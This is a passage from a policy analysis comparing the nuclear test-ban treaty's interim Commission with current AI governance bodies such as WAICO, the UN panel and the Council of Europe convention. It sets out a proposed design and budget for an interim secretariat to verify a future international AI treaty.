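The percentages are invented, but any similar pair gives a similar result. Fourteen years of deadlock should hardly change anyone's mind, because deadlock was likely either way. Early expectations are also no guide. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) quotes Ban Ki-moon, who once chaired the Commission, as saying in 2012 that he had believed the treaty would be in force by then. His disappointment shows that people underestimated the obstacles, but it doesn't show which obstacle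 mattered most.

The Commission has probably helped a few small countries to ratify, had no effect on India, and made it slightly easier for the United States to stay out. The last effect is the most harmful if it is real, but the evidence for it is one government's stated policy, and that government had other reasons to reject the treaty. On balance, the Commission looks more like a way of surviving the deadlock than a cause of it. The chemical weapons case does not settle the matter, because no single state could block the convention that commission prepared for.

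### Indicators for an overseer

Counts of stations and ratifications are weak evidence of whether an interim body is bringing its treaty closer to entry into force. The indicators below are more useful because they should differ depending on whether the body is advancing the treaty or replacing it.

| Indicator | Sign of advance | Sign of substitution | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the missing states | A bill, a hearing or a date for a vote | No step for ten years or more | No Annex 2 ratification since 2012, and one withdrawn |
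| Reasons for staying out | Governments stop raising verification | Governments treat the data and moratorium as enough | The United States took the second line in 2018 |
| Time from signing to ratifying | Months | Many years | Four of the five states that signed since 2018 have ratified; Somalia has not |
| Work needed only after entry into force | Members finish the inspection manual and clarification rules | Members put this work off and expand data services | A full exercise in Namibia, but the manual is still a draft |
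| Conferences on entry into force | Missing states make commitments with dates | The same appeals every two years | The same appeals |

The fourth indicator deserves more attention than it gets because an inspection manual is useful only if inspections are coming, whereas tsunami warnings and earthquake data are valuable without a treaty. Members have a reason to finish the manual if they expect the treaty to enter into force, but not if they have settled into the interim arrangement. Ichimasa noted in 2008 that several signatories already thought it unrealistic to pay for a large inspection exercise every four years when the treaty's future was so uncertain. The gaps between exercises have been six and twelve years.

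An overseer should write down in advance what each possible result would mean, since almost any result can be made to fit either view afterwards. American ratification would be the best test. If China followed within two or three years, the long wait would have been mostly due to the United States. If China remained a signatory, with its seat on the Commission and its access to the data, but did nothing more, the case that the Commission had replaced the treaty would be much stronger.

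## AI organizations and treaty proposals as of late 2026

No treaty limits how powerful AI systems may become, so AI has no equivalent of the Commission. Governments have created several bodies that do part of such a commission's work, like assembling experts, comparing tests or agreeing on standards. None of them can check whether a state or a company is keeping to a limit.

| Body | Legal basis | United States | China | Checks on members |
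|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed in July 2026, needs three ratifications | Outside | Host, first to approve ratification | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution | Voted against appointing its members | Voted for | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Non-binding statements | Founding member | Outside | None; members compare testing methods |
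| Council of Europe's AI convention | Treaty opened for signature in 2024 | Signed | Not signed | Parties will report on themselves |

### The organization in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists the first 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that these members have nearly half the world's population, but the share is closer to 40%. Four of the 37 (China, Iran, Pakistan and Russia) are also among the nine states keeping the test-ban treaty from entering into force.

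The agreement mentions AI risks, but most of the organization's tasks concern development. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described it article by article (2026). The organization will match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build their skills, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source software. It will deal only with civilian AI. None of its tasks involves verification, and members have not promised to limit anything that an inspector could check. When the agreement was signed, the state broadcaster CCTV assured governments that joining would not place unnecessary restrictions on their AI development.

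Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding rules, perhaps as principles and guidelines. That seems unlikely, given China's assurance and the agreement's references to coordinating members' policies. WAICO's work on standards may have more effect. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and asks whether they will adopt Chinese standards.

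The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to the official text released by Xinhua, so two more states would be enough. No single state can hold up WAICO, as some states can with the test ban treaty, but WAICO could open with very few members.

Magliveras worries about how it would then take decisions. Two thirds of the members make a quorum, and if they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 of those could carry a decision. With three members, a meeting would need two. Magliveras warns that one vote could then be enough, but this is true only if the other member present abstains.

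WAICO has little need for an interim body. The wait for three ratifications may be short, and WAICO has no monitoring system that must work on the first day. The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat, and Magliveras describes no preparatory commission to act before those bodies exist. China and the other founding members are preparing the organization themselves. SESEC reported in August that they had not settled the leadership, and on 9 November China's foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organization running, according to the business news site Yicai. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also reported continuing preparations. None of these accounts mentions an interim secretariat or budget.

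Once WAICO opens, its members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The organization may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's work. Even so, an AI company could help pay for a body that coordinates standards for its products. A member can withdraw with a year's notice.

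### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and others. The panel produced a preliminary report in July 2026, and the dialogue first met the same month.

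The UN panel summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel is closer to the UN's climate panel, which assesses the science but does not measure emissions, than to the Group of Scientific Experts, the seismologists whose job was to design and test a monitoring system.

Magliveras says that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The seismologists also worked without treaty talks for most of their twenty years. The larger problem is that nobody has asked the UN panel to work out how states could verify an agreement. The General Assembly could give the panel that task or create a separate group, though a similar idea for nuclear disarmament has made little progress.

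### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union launched an international network in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

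The international network of AI safety institutes is AI's closest equivalent to the seismologists' global trials. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results. The seismologists had similar trouble in their 1984 trial. If governments ever agreed to limit what AI models can do, they would need tests that produced the same results in different laboratories.

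But the network has no treaty, and its members mostly depend on companies to let them examine unreleased models. China is not a member, whereas the seismologists' group included both superpowers almost from the start. China could see even a very good test as a rival's standard if only the United States and its partners had developed it.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's work well and drops the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from their own names.

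### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence or limit how powerful a model may be.

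The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the treaty. The database gives no date for its entry into force for the EU, so the treaty evidently still lacked the ratifications it needs.

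The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its member states are, but they have generally left it to the EU to join for them, so the three will probably have to come from European countries outside the EU, such as Iceland, Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This condition is much easier to meet than the test ban's, because no single country can keep the treaty from entering into force.

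States have continued to sign the treaty, but slowly. Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June. Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States have also signed, but China has not. Georgia has signed both this treaty and the WAICO agreement, so governments can sign both. According to ENSURED (2025), a European research project, the treaty's value will depend on whether states outside Europe ratify it.

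The Council of Europe's AI convention has no separate interim body because the Council already has staff and a budget. In November 2024 the committee that had negotiated the convention adopted a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, which governments and companies can use before the treaty is in force. An existing organization can therefore do useful groundwork without a preparatory commission. The arrangement works partly because the treaty requires little work from that organization. Once the treaty is in force, each party will have to report to a conference of all the parties on its own compliance, but no international staff will visit laboratories or data centres.

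### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The United States opposes giving the United Nations a leading role in AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. At the July dialogue, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters.

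The United States has still cooperated on AI in smaller groups. It helped found the testing network, and in July it was preparing for its first official AI talks with China under President Trump. It also signed the Council of Europe's convention, but that was under President Biden, and a signature alone binds it to very little.

China supports the UN's work and describes its own cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a way to meet the needs of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

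China is more supportive of international organizations than the United States is, but this has required little sacrifice so far, because the organizations it supports do not restrict its laboratories. An organization that trains officials and shares software is easier to support than one that counts chips. Neither government publicly supports opening its own AI data centres to foreign inspectors. A verification body would need both governments to take part, since the leading AI companies are American and Chinese.

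### Proposals for stricter agreements

Researchers outside government have gone much further. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting common standards of oversight. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

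One of their models was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has never had a founding treaty. The G7 created it in 1989, and it puts pressure on other governments by publishing lists of those that fall short. Such a body can start work as soon as a few large economies agree, so it avoids the long wait between signature and entry into force. But it relies on its members being important customers or suppliers, and it would be hard to put such pressure on the United States or China.

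The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal made in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. More than 200 prominent people signed it, but it left governments to decide what the limits should be and how to enforce them. In August 2026, Magliveras saw no sign of treaty talks at the UN.

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The members would monitor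 smaller training runs and move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into supervised facilities. The draft would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The institute thought in November 2025 that these limits would work if governments adopted them at once, but it acknowledged that the political will did not exist. It also warned that new methods of building AI could weaken them. A long wait for ratification would therefore do more harm here than it has done to the test ban. A nuclear explosion is the same thing now as it was in 1996, but a limit on computing becomes looser as programmers learn to do more with less. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, and that the agreement takes five years to enter into force:

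computing at the time of signing that would match the limit five years later = 10²⁴ × 2⁵ = 3.2 × 10²⁵

The limit would then allow models as capable as those that would have needed 32 times as much computing when governments signed. Somebody would have to keep revising the threshold before the agreement became binding, and the test-ban Commission has never had a comparable job.

In an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, institute researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart surveyed ways to check such promises. They found that many of the best technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often replace them. For example, if a chip cannot reliably record what it has been used for, inspectors can visit the data centre. The paper does not propose an institution, so it does not describe an interim phase.

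The finding is more encouraging about the technical problems than the diplomatic ones. In 1963 a dispute over inspections helped keep underground tests out of the first test ban. AI inspections might also expose companies' commercial secrets, and both governments regard advanced AI as important to national security.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) came closest to recommending something like the Commission. Baker concluded that verifying an AI agreement could be about as manageable as verifying past nuclear agreements if governments prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its owners' secrets. They would also need to build "an initial, incomplete verification system" with enough legal authority and precedent that they could fill its gaps quickly once they wanted a stricter agreement.

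The second recommendation fairly describes what the Commission did with the test ban's network from 1997. But the Commission started with a finished treaty and well-tested seismic methods, and Baker's first recommendation shows how much of that groundwork AI still lacks. He was also thinking mainly of AI that depends on thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. If developers can build dangerous systems with far fewer chips, an incomplete network of monitored data centres would leave larger gaps than he expected.

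## Setting up an AI secretariat before a treaty binds

The Commission had a finished treaty to prepare for, and an AI body would need at least the outline of one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a modest version, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computing and accept monitoring of it. Neither would have to stop building stronger models, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. The steps below assume that these two governments and others are working towards such a treaty.

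### Where the comparison with seismology fails

Monitoring stations can detect the seismic waves from an underground explosion without the tester's consent, but most of the evidence of an AI training run stays inside a data centre, which usually belongs to a company.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of catching violations by how much consent they need. Five need little or none: satellite images, whistleblowers, and records of electricity use, customs and payments. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the state's approval. The last two use chips that report their own location or misuse, so they need rules for chip makers.

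Outside evidence is best at finding large data centres, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, but much worse at showing what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also looks at network traffic and processor activity has recognized training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

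A government could also hide a data centre underground or spread a training run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

The Commission also needs consent, but from the states that host its stations rather than the state under suspicion. A station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 event at Lop Nur in China, but no instrument in Kazakhstan could show what a Chinese data centre was computing. If a state refuses to host a monitoring station, stations in neighbouring countries can partly fill the gap. An AI body shut out of a data centre would have only indirect evidence of what happened there.

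Records of chip use are also more sensitive than seismograms. They could show how a company organizes its AI training and how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, whereas a seismogram reveals little about how a bomb works. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments that fear spying restrict their data, and their rivals become less certain and demand more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

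Finally, a nuclear explosion is itself the violation, but the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Some models gain abilities after training by using more computing on each answer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. They find no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur.

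Much of the organizational comparison still holds. Rivals can test methods together before they agree on a treaty, and a technical body can collect evidence without deciding who is guilty. The largest training runs also need thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would have a limited number of sites to watch.

### Decades of preparation, months of progress

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years, and the Secretariat then took about three years to certify its first stations. AI moves much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They measure a task, usually in software, by how long it takes a skilled person, and look for the length at which a model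 succeeds half the time. If this pace continued for the three years that the Secretariat needed:

growth in task length = 2^(36 ÷ 3.6) = 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 times

This is an illustration, not a forecast, since the trend could slow down or speed up. The estimated pace looks fairly solid, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were off by 10%, growth over three years would still be between 500-fold and 2,200-fold.

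The most useful verification hardware will take longer than that. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely record their own work, and four more years to get enough of them into use. A body that waited for these chips would begin work in the early to mid-2030s.

The secretariat would have to start with simpler methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need relatively little preparation, but a government with loyal staff might defeat them. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get round these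 until engineers have done much more work on them.

### Trials first, then a founding resolution

Joint trials should come first because they need no treaty and can show what a treaty could realistically require. Governments are more likely to trust the results of official trials, which they run themselves, but researchers and companies can start unofficial ones sooner. The existing network of AI safety institutes is poorly suited to running the trials because China is not a member.

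The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, which set a precedent for official trials between rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites these measurements and argues that competitors have good reason to work together on verification, since they all gain if everyone adopts the same methods.

Unofficial work has already started. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot checks declared work by repeating some of the computation. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Joint trials should copy this arrangement, because a developer testing its own product has an incentive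 to stop testing once it works.

Daley recommends short cycles that participants can revise, beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Six months would be a sensible length, with a public report after each cycle. Fortune (2026) reported in July that researchers at leading AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

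Once the trials have produced a workable method, governments could sign the treaty and create the interim body by resolution on the same day. They could instead leave verification to the two leading powers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each run a separate effort. This would be quicker to arrange, but other countries would have to choose which of the two to believe.

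Precedent supports a shared body if many states take part. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with more parties used an organization's inspectors in 47% of cases. Organizations also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another did.

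The resolution could take effect at once, as the Commission's did. It should state that it is binding, and the signatories should register it with the United Nations, to avoid a dispute over its legal status like the one over the Commission's resolution.

### What the body may run provisionally

A broad mandate lets the body respond to new technology, while a closed list of tasks reassures governments that it will not acquire new powers. AI changes too quickly for a closed list, so a better compromise is to give the body a broad mandate to prepare for the treaty but strictly list the data it may collect. The resolution should also state what the body may operate before the treaty enters into force, to avoid repeating the long argument over the words "as necessary" in the Commission's mandate.

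Before the treaty binds, the interim body could receive voluntary declarations, run tests and visit sites by invitation. It should not be able to demand entry or declare that a state has broken the rules. Daley wants the monitored party to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The interim body could allow this check from its first visit, which might persuade a nervous company to let inspectors in.

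The resolution must also specify who can change the computing threshold while states are still ratifying, because better methods will gradually weaken it. The full membership could decide, as in Vienna, but it might meet only twice a year. A small board would be faster. On the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). An AI board could reserve seats for the states with the most computing power and elect the rest by region.

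Members should also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring. Negotiators already have a model, because Article IV of the multilateral test-ban treaty has similar language. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, however, found such clauses only in two-party treaties, so they think one would be new for a treaty with many parties.

### Entry into force and contributions

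No single state should be able to prevent the treaty from entering into force. This is harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear testing because only two countries lead the field. Requiring both to ratify would let either one block the treaty, but if neither has to ratify, it could enter into force with nothing important to monitor.

One solution is to let the organization open before the treaty's limits bind the United States and China. The treaty could enter into force after 20 ratifications, including any three of the six states with the most AI chips. Each of the two rivals could ratify on condition that the limits would not bind it until the other had ratified too. This idea, which also came up in the test-ban talks, would let the permanent organization open without requiring either country to accept the limits first, though the organization might then go years without its most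 important members.

The obvious choice for setting contributions is the United Nations scale, which governments already accept. Governments could instead base contributions on each state's computing power, which would put more of the cost on the countries that cause most of the work. But that would make the body even more dependent on its two largest payers and give states a reason to understate how many chips they have.

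Companies could also pay fees, but a body that inspects them should not rely on their money. The safest choice is to assess members on the United Nations scale with a lower maximum share, charge interest on late payments, and have members fill a reserve before the body hires most of its staff.

### Recruiting staff and agreeing access

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI secretariat that paid at the inspectors' level would struggle to hire and keep such engineers. Matching company pay would require a much larger budget, and the engineers would earn several times as much as their director.

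Companies could lend engineers instead, which would be fast and cheap, but a borrowed engineer might have to inspect a competitor or the company they expected to return to. The body should pay market rates to a small group of permanent specialists and use a larger number of ordinary inspectors for jobs such as counting chips and checking seals. It should not copy the chemical weapons organization's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of experienced staff.

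Access requires agreement among the body, the host government and the company. The Commission negotiated with one host after another, which was slow. To avoid this, an AI body should attach a standard agreement to its founding resolution, and states should promise to pass any laws needed to make companies comply. States could still negotiate changes for a military site, starting from the standard agreement.

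METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes one case of invited access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, an AI company, for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

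Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not properly check them. A rival government would be even less likely to accept conclusions on trust. The standard agreement should therefore let a small panel, trusted by both governments, see the evidence withheld from the public.

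### Review and handover

A fixed end date would let one member block the body's renewal, while an open-ended body might outlive its purpose. A compulsory review, which the Commission lacks, would be better here too, but it should happen every two years. At the current pace, the tasks that AI models can complete would become about a hundred times longer in those two years, so waiting five or ten would make little sense.

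The treaty's limits need their own review. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the treaties he surveyed specified conditions for ending altogether. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify when states could safely develop more powerful AI. The interim body could draft those conditions while states are still ratifying the treaty.

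Finke also suggests that a state should give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. The same notice period would help the interim body by giving its other members some time to replace a departing state's money and remove equipment from that state's sites.

The founding resolution should say what happens to the body if the treaty enters into force and if governments abandon it. If the treaty enters into force, the permanent organization should take over the body's staff, property, debts and records. If governments abandon it, a liquidator should pay the debts and return or destroy the companies' confidential data. The Commission's resolution covers only entry into force. An AI body would hold more commercially valuable records, so companies would be wise to ask what happens if the treaty is abandoned before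 they give the body access.

### Work that need not wait for the treaty

The interim body could begin with six tasks.

| Task | How to begin | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Test protocols | Laboratories in several countries run the same test on the same model | Their results still disagree after two rounds, or models outgrow the test before members adopt it |
| Chip register | Owners report their chips, and manufacturers report sales | The totals do not match, and nobody explains the difference |
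| Notices of training runs | Members announce large runs before they start | The public learns of large runs that nobody declared |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious failures in a common format | Journalists or outside researchers keep finding incidents first |
| Trial inspections by invitation | A host opens a working data centre, and organizers plant violations for inspectors to find | Hosts offer only easy sites, or withhold the evidence behind the main findings |
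| Attacks on monitoring equipment | An independent team tries to fool each device | Reports never include a failure |

Test protocols will need frequent replacement. The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 have mostly lasted, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI abilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A protocol that takes three years to agree would probably be obsolete by the time it was adopted.

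The chip register can start with simple technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with access to data centres could immediately count chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The body would still have to look for chips outside the declared sites by comparing the register with factory output, customs records and electricity use.

That comparison matters because states can lie. Wasil, Barnett and their coauthors describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Biological Weapons Convention did not catch the programme because it relied too heavily on states' own reports. Current AI rules have a similar weakness. Ansari found that neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check the computing figures developers report.

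Incident reporting could build on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. An international version should protect companies that report promptly, or they will have a reason to keep quiet. A sudden rise in reports might simply mean that developers had started to cooperate.

Invited inspections should include planted violations, as the Commission's exercise in Namibia did, so that organizers can measure what inspectors miss. Inspectors would learn very little from a series of smooth visits to facilities that one company chose to show them, so some visits should be to military or mixed-use sites, where the real arguments about access would arise.

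The body could also rehearse decisions that it doesn't yet have the power to make. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a powerful country or its friends. Until the treaty is in force, the secretariat could privately tell members which events would have triggered an inspection. If most turned out to be innocent, members could adjust the rule before it had consequences.

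### A worked budget

The calculation below estimates how much such a body would cost and whether it could survive if its members failed to pay. It makes six assumptions and uses the Vienna Secretariat as a starting point. The CTBTO's annual report for 2025 lists 325 staff, including 164 professionals who work on verification.

1. The AI body has the same number of staff and the same basic budget, $139.3 million a year. Its computers and inspections cost as much as Vienna's stations and data centre.
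2. Half of the 164 verification professionals, or 82, are senior AI engineers.
3. Each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the bottom of the range for leading companies. The basic budget already includes $105,000 for each, the middle of the range for inspectors.
4. One member owes 22% of the budget and pays nothing.
5. Other members, who together owe 20%, always pay exactly one year late. China's rate on the United Nations scale is about 20%, so this could be a single country.
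6. Everyone else pays on time, the budget stays the same for two years, and the body has no reserve.

The higher pay adds almost a quarter to the budget:

extra pay = 82 × ($500,000 − $105,000) = $32.4 million

total budget = $139.3 million + $32.4 million = $171.7 million

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills sent to members | 171.7 | 171.7 |
| Never paid by the largest contributor | −37.8 | −37.8 |
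| Not yet paid by late members | −34.3 | −34.3 |
| Late payments from the year before | 0 | +34.3 |
| Cash received | 99.6 | 133.9 |
| Shortfall | 72.1 | 37.8 |

In the first year the body receives only 58% of its budget. Dismissing all 82 engineers on the first day would save $41 million, but the body would still be $31 million short and would have nobody to examine the most difficult evidence. Even if they weren't dismissed, many would leave as soon as their salaries were in doubt, because AI companies would hire them.

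The late payments cause a large shortage only once, because money that arrives late one year helps pay for the next. The default costs another $37.8 million every year. A reserve of $72 million, about five months' spending, would cover the first year, but the body would then need to cut its budget or find another contributor. If members limited the largest share to 15%, a default would cost $25.8 million a year.

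The result depends heavily on the third assumption. At $1 million per engineer, the budget would rise to about $213 million and the first-year shortfall to $89 million. At $3 million, the budget would be about $377 million. If the body needed only 20 such specialists and paid them $1 million each, its budget would be about $157 million. It should therefore first find out which jobs require them.

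### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is that technical work cannot create an agreement that governments do not want, as Daley himself points out. If the leading country expects a lasting advantage from reaching more powerful AI first, it has little reason to warn its rival, even if the rival is eager to cooperate.

Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, think it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out their own policies. For now, they suggest confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risks by being more open without agreeing to limits. These would cost less than a secretariat and be easier to abandon if they failed.

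Starting early could also do harm. Engineers might spend years learning to monitor training runs before governments decide they are more worried about how companies use finished models. A leak from a trial inspection could make companies refuse all later ones. Governments could also point to the new body as proof that they were dealing with the problem, just as the test-ban network may have made it easier for the United States to stay outside the treaty.

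*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), draws a different conclusion from the same history. It describes the test ban as a case in which countries solved the measurement problem but not the political one, yet it still recommends developing technical tools well before anyone needs them, because cooperation would be much harder without them.

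That argument is stronger for AI than it was for the test ban. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they studied would need years of research, so governments that waited for a crisis would have few reliable tools when they wanted an agreement. Ansari adds that a few manufacturers now make almost all advanced chips, which makes it easier for governments to introduce new hardware, but this concentration may not last.

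The two positions are easier to reconcile if governments build the system in stages. Trials, common tests and invited inspections are cheap, and they would be useful even if each country only regulated its own companies. A secretariat with 325 staff is a much larger commitment. Governments should not create it until the United States and China have each allowed the other's experts into a working data centre at least once. If neither will do that for a trial, they are unlikely to accept inspectors under a treaty.
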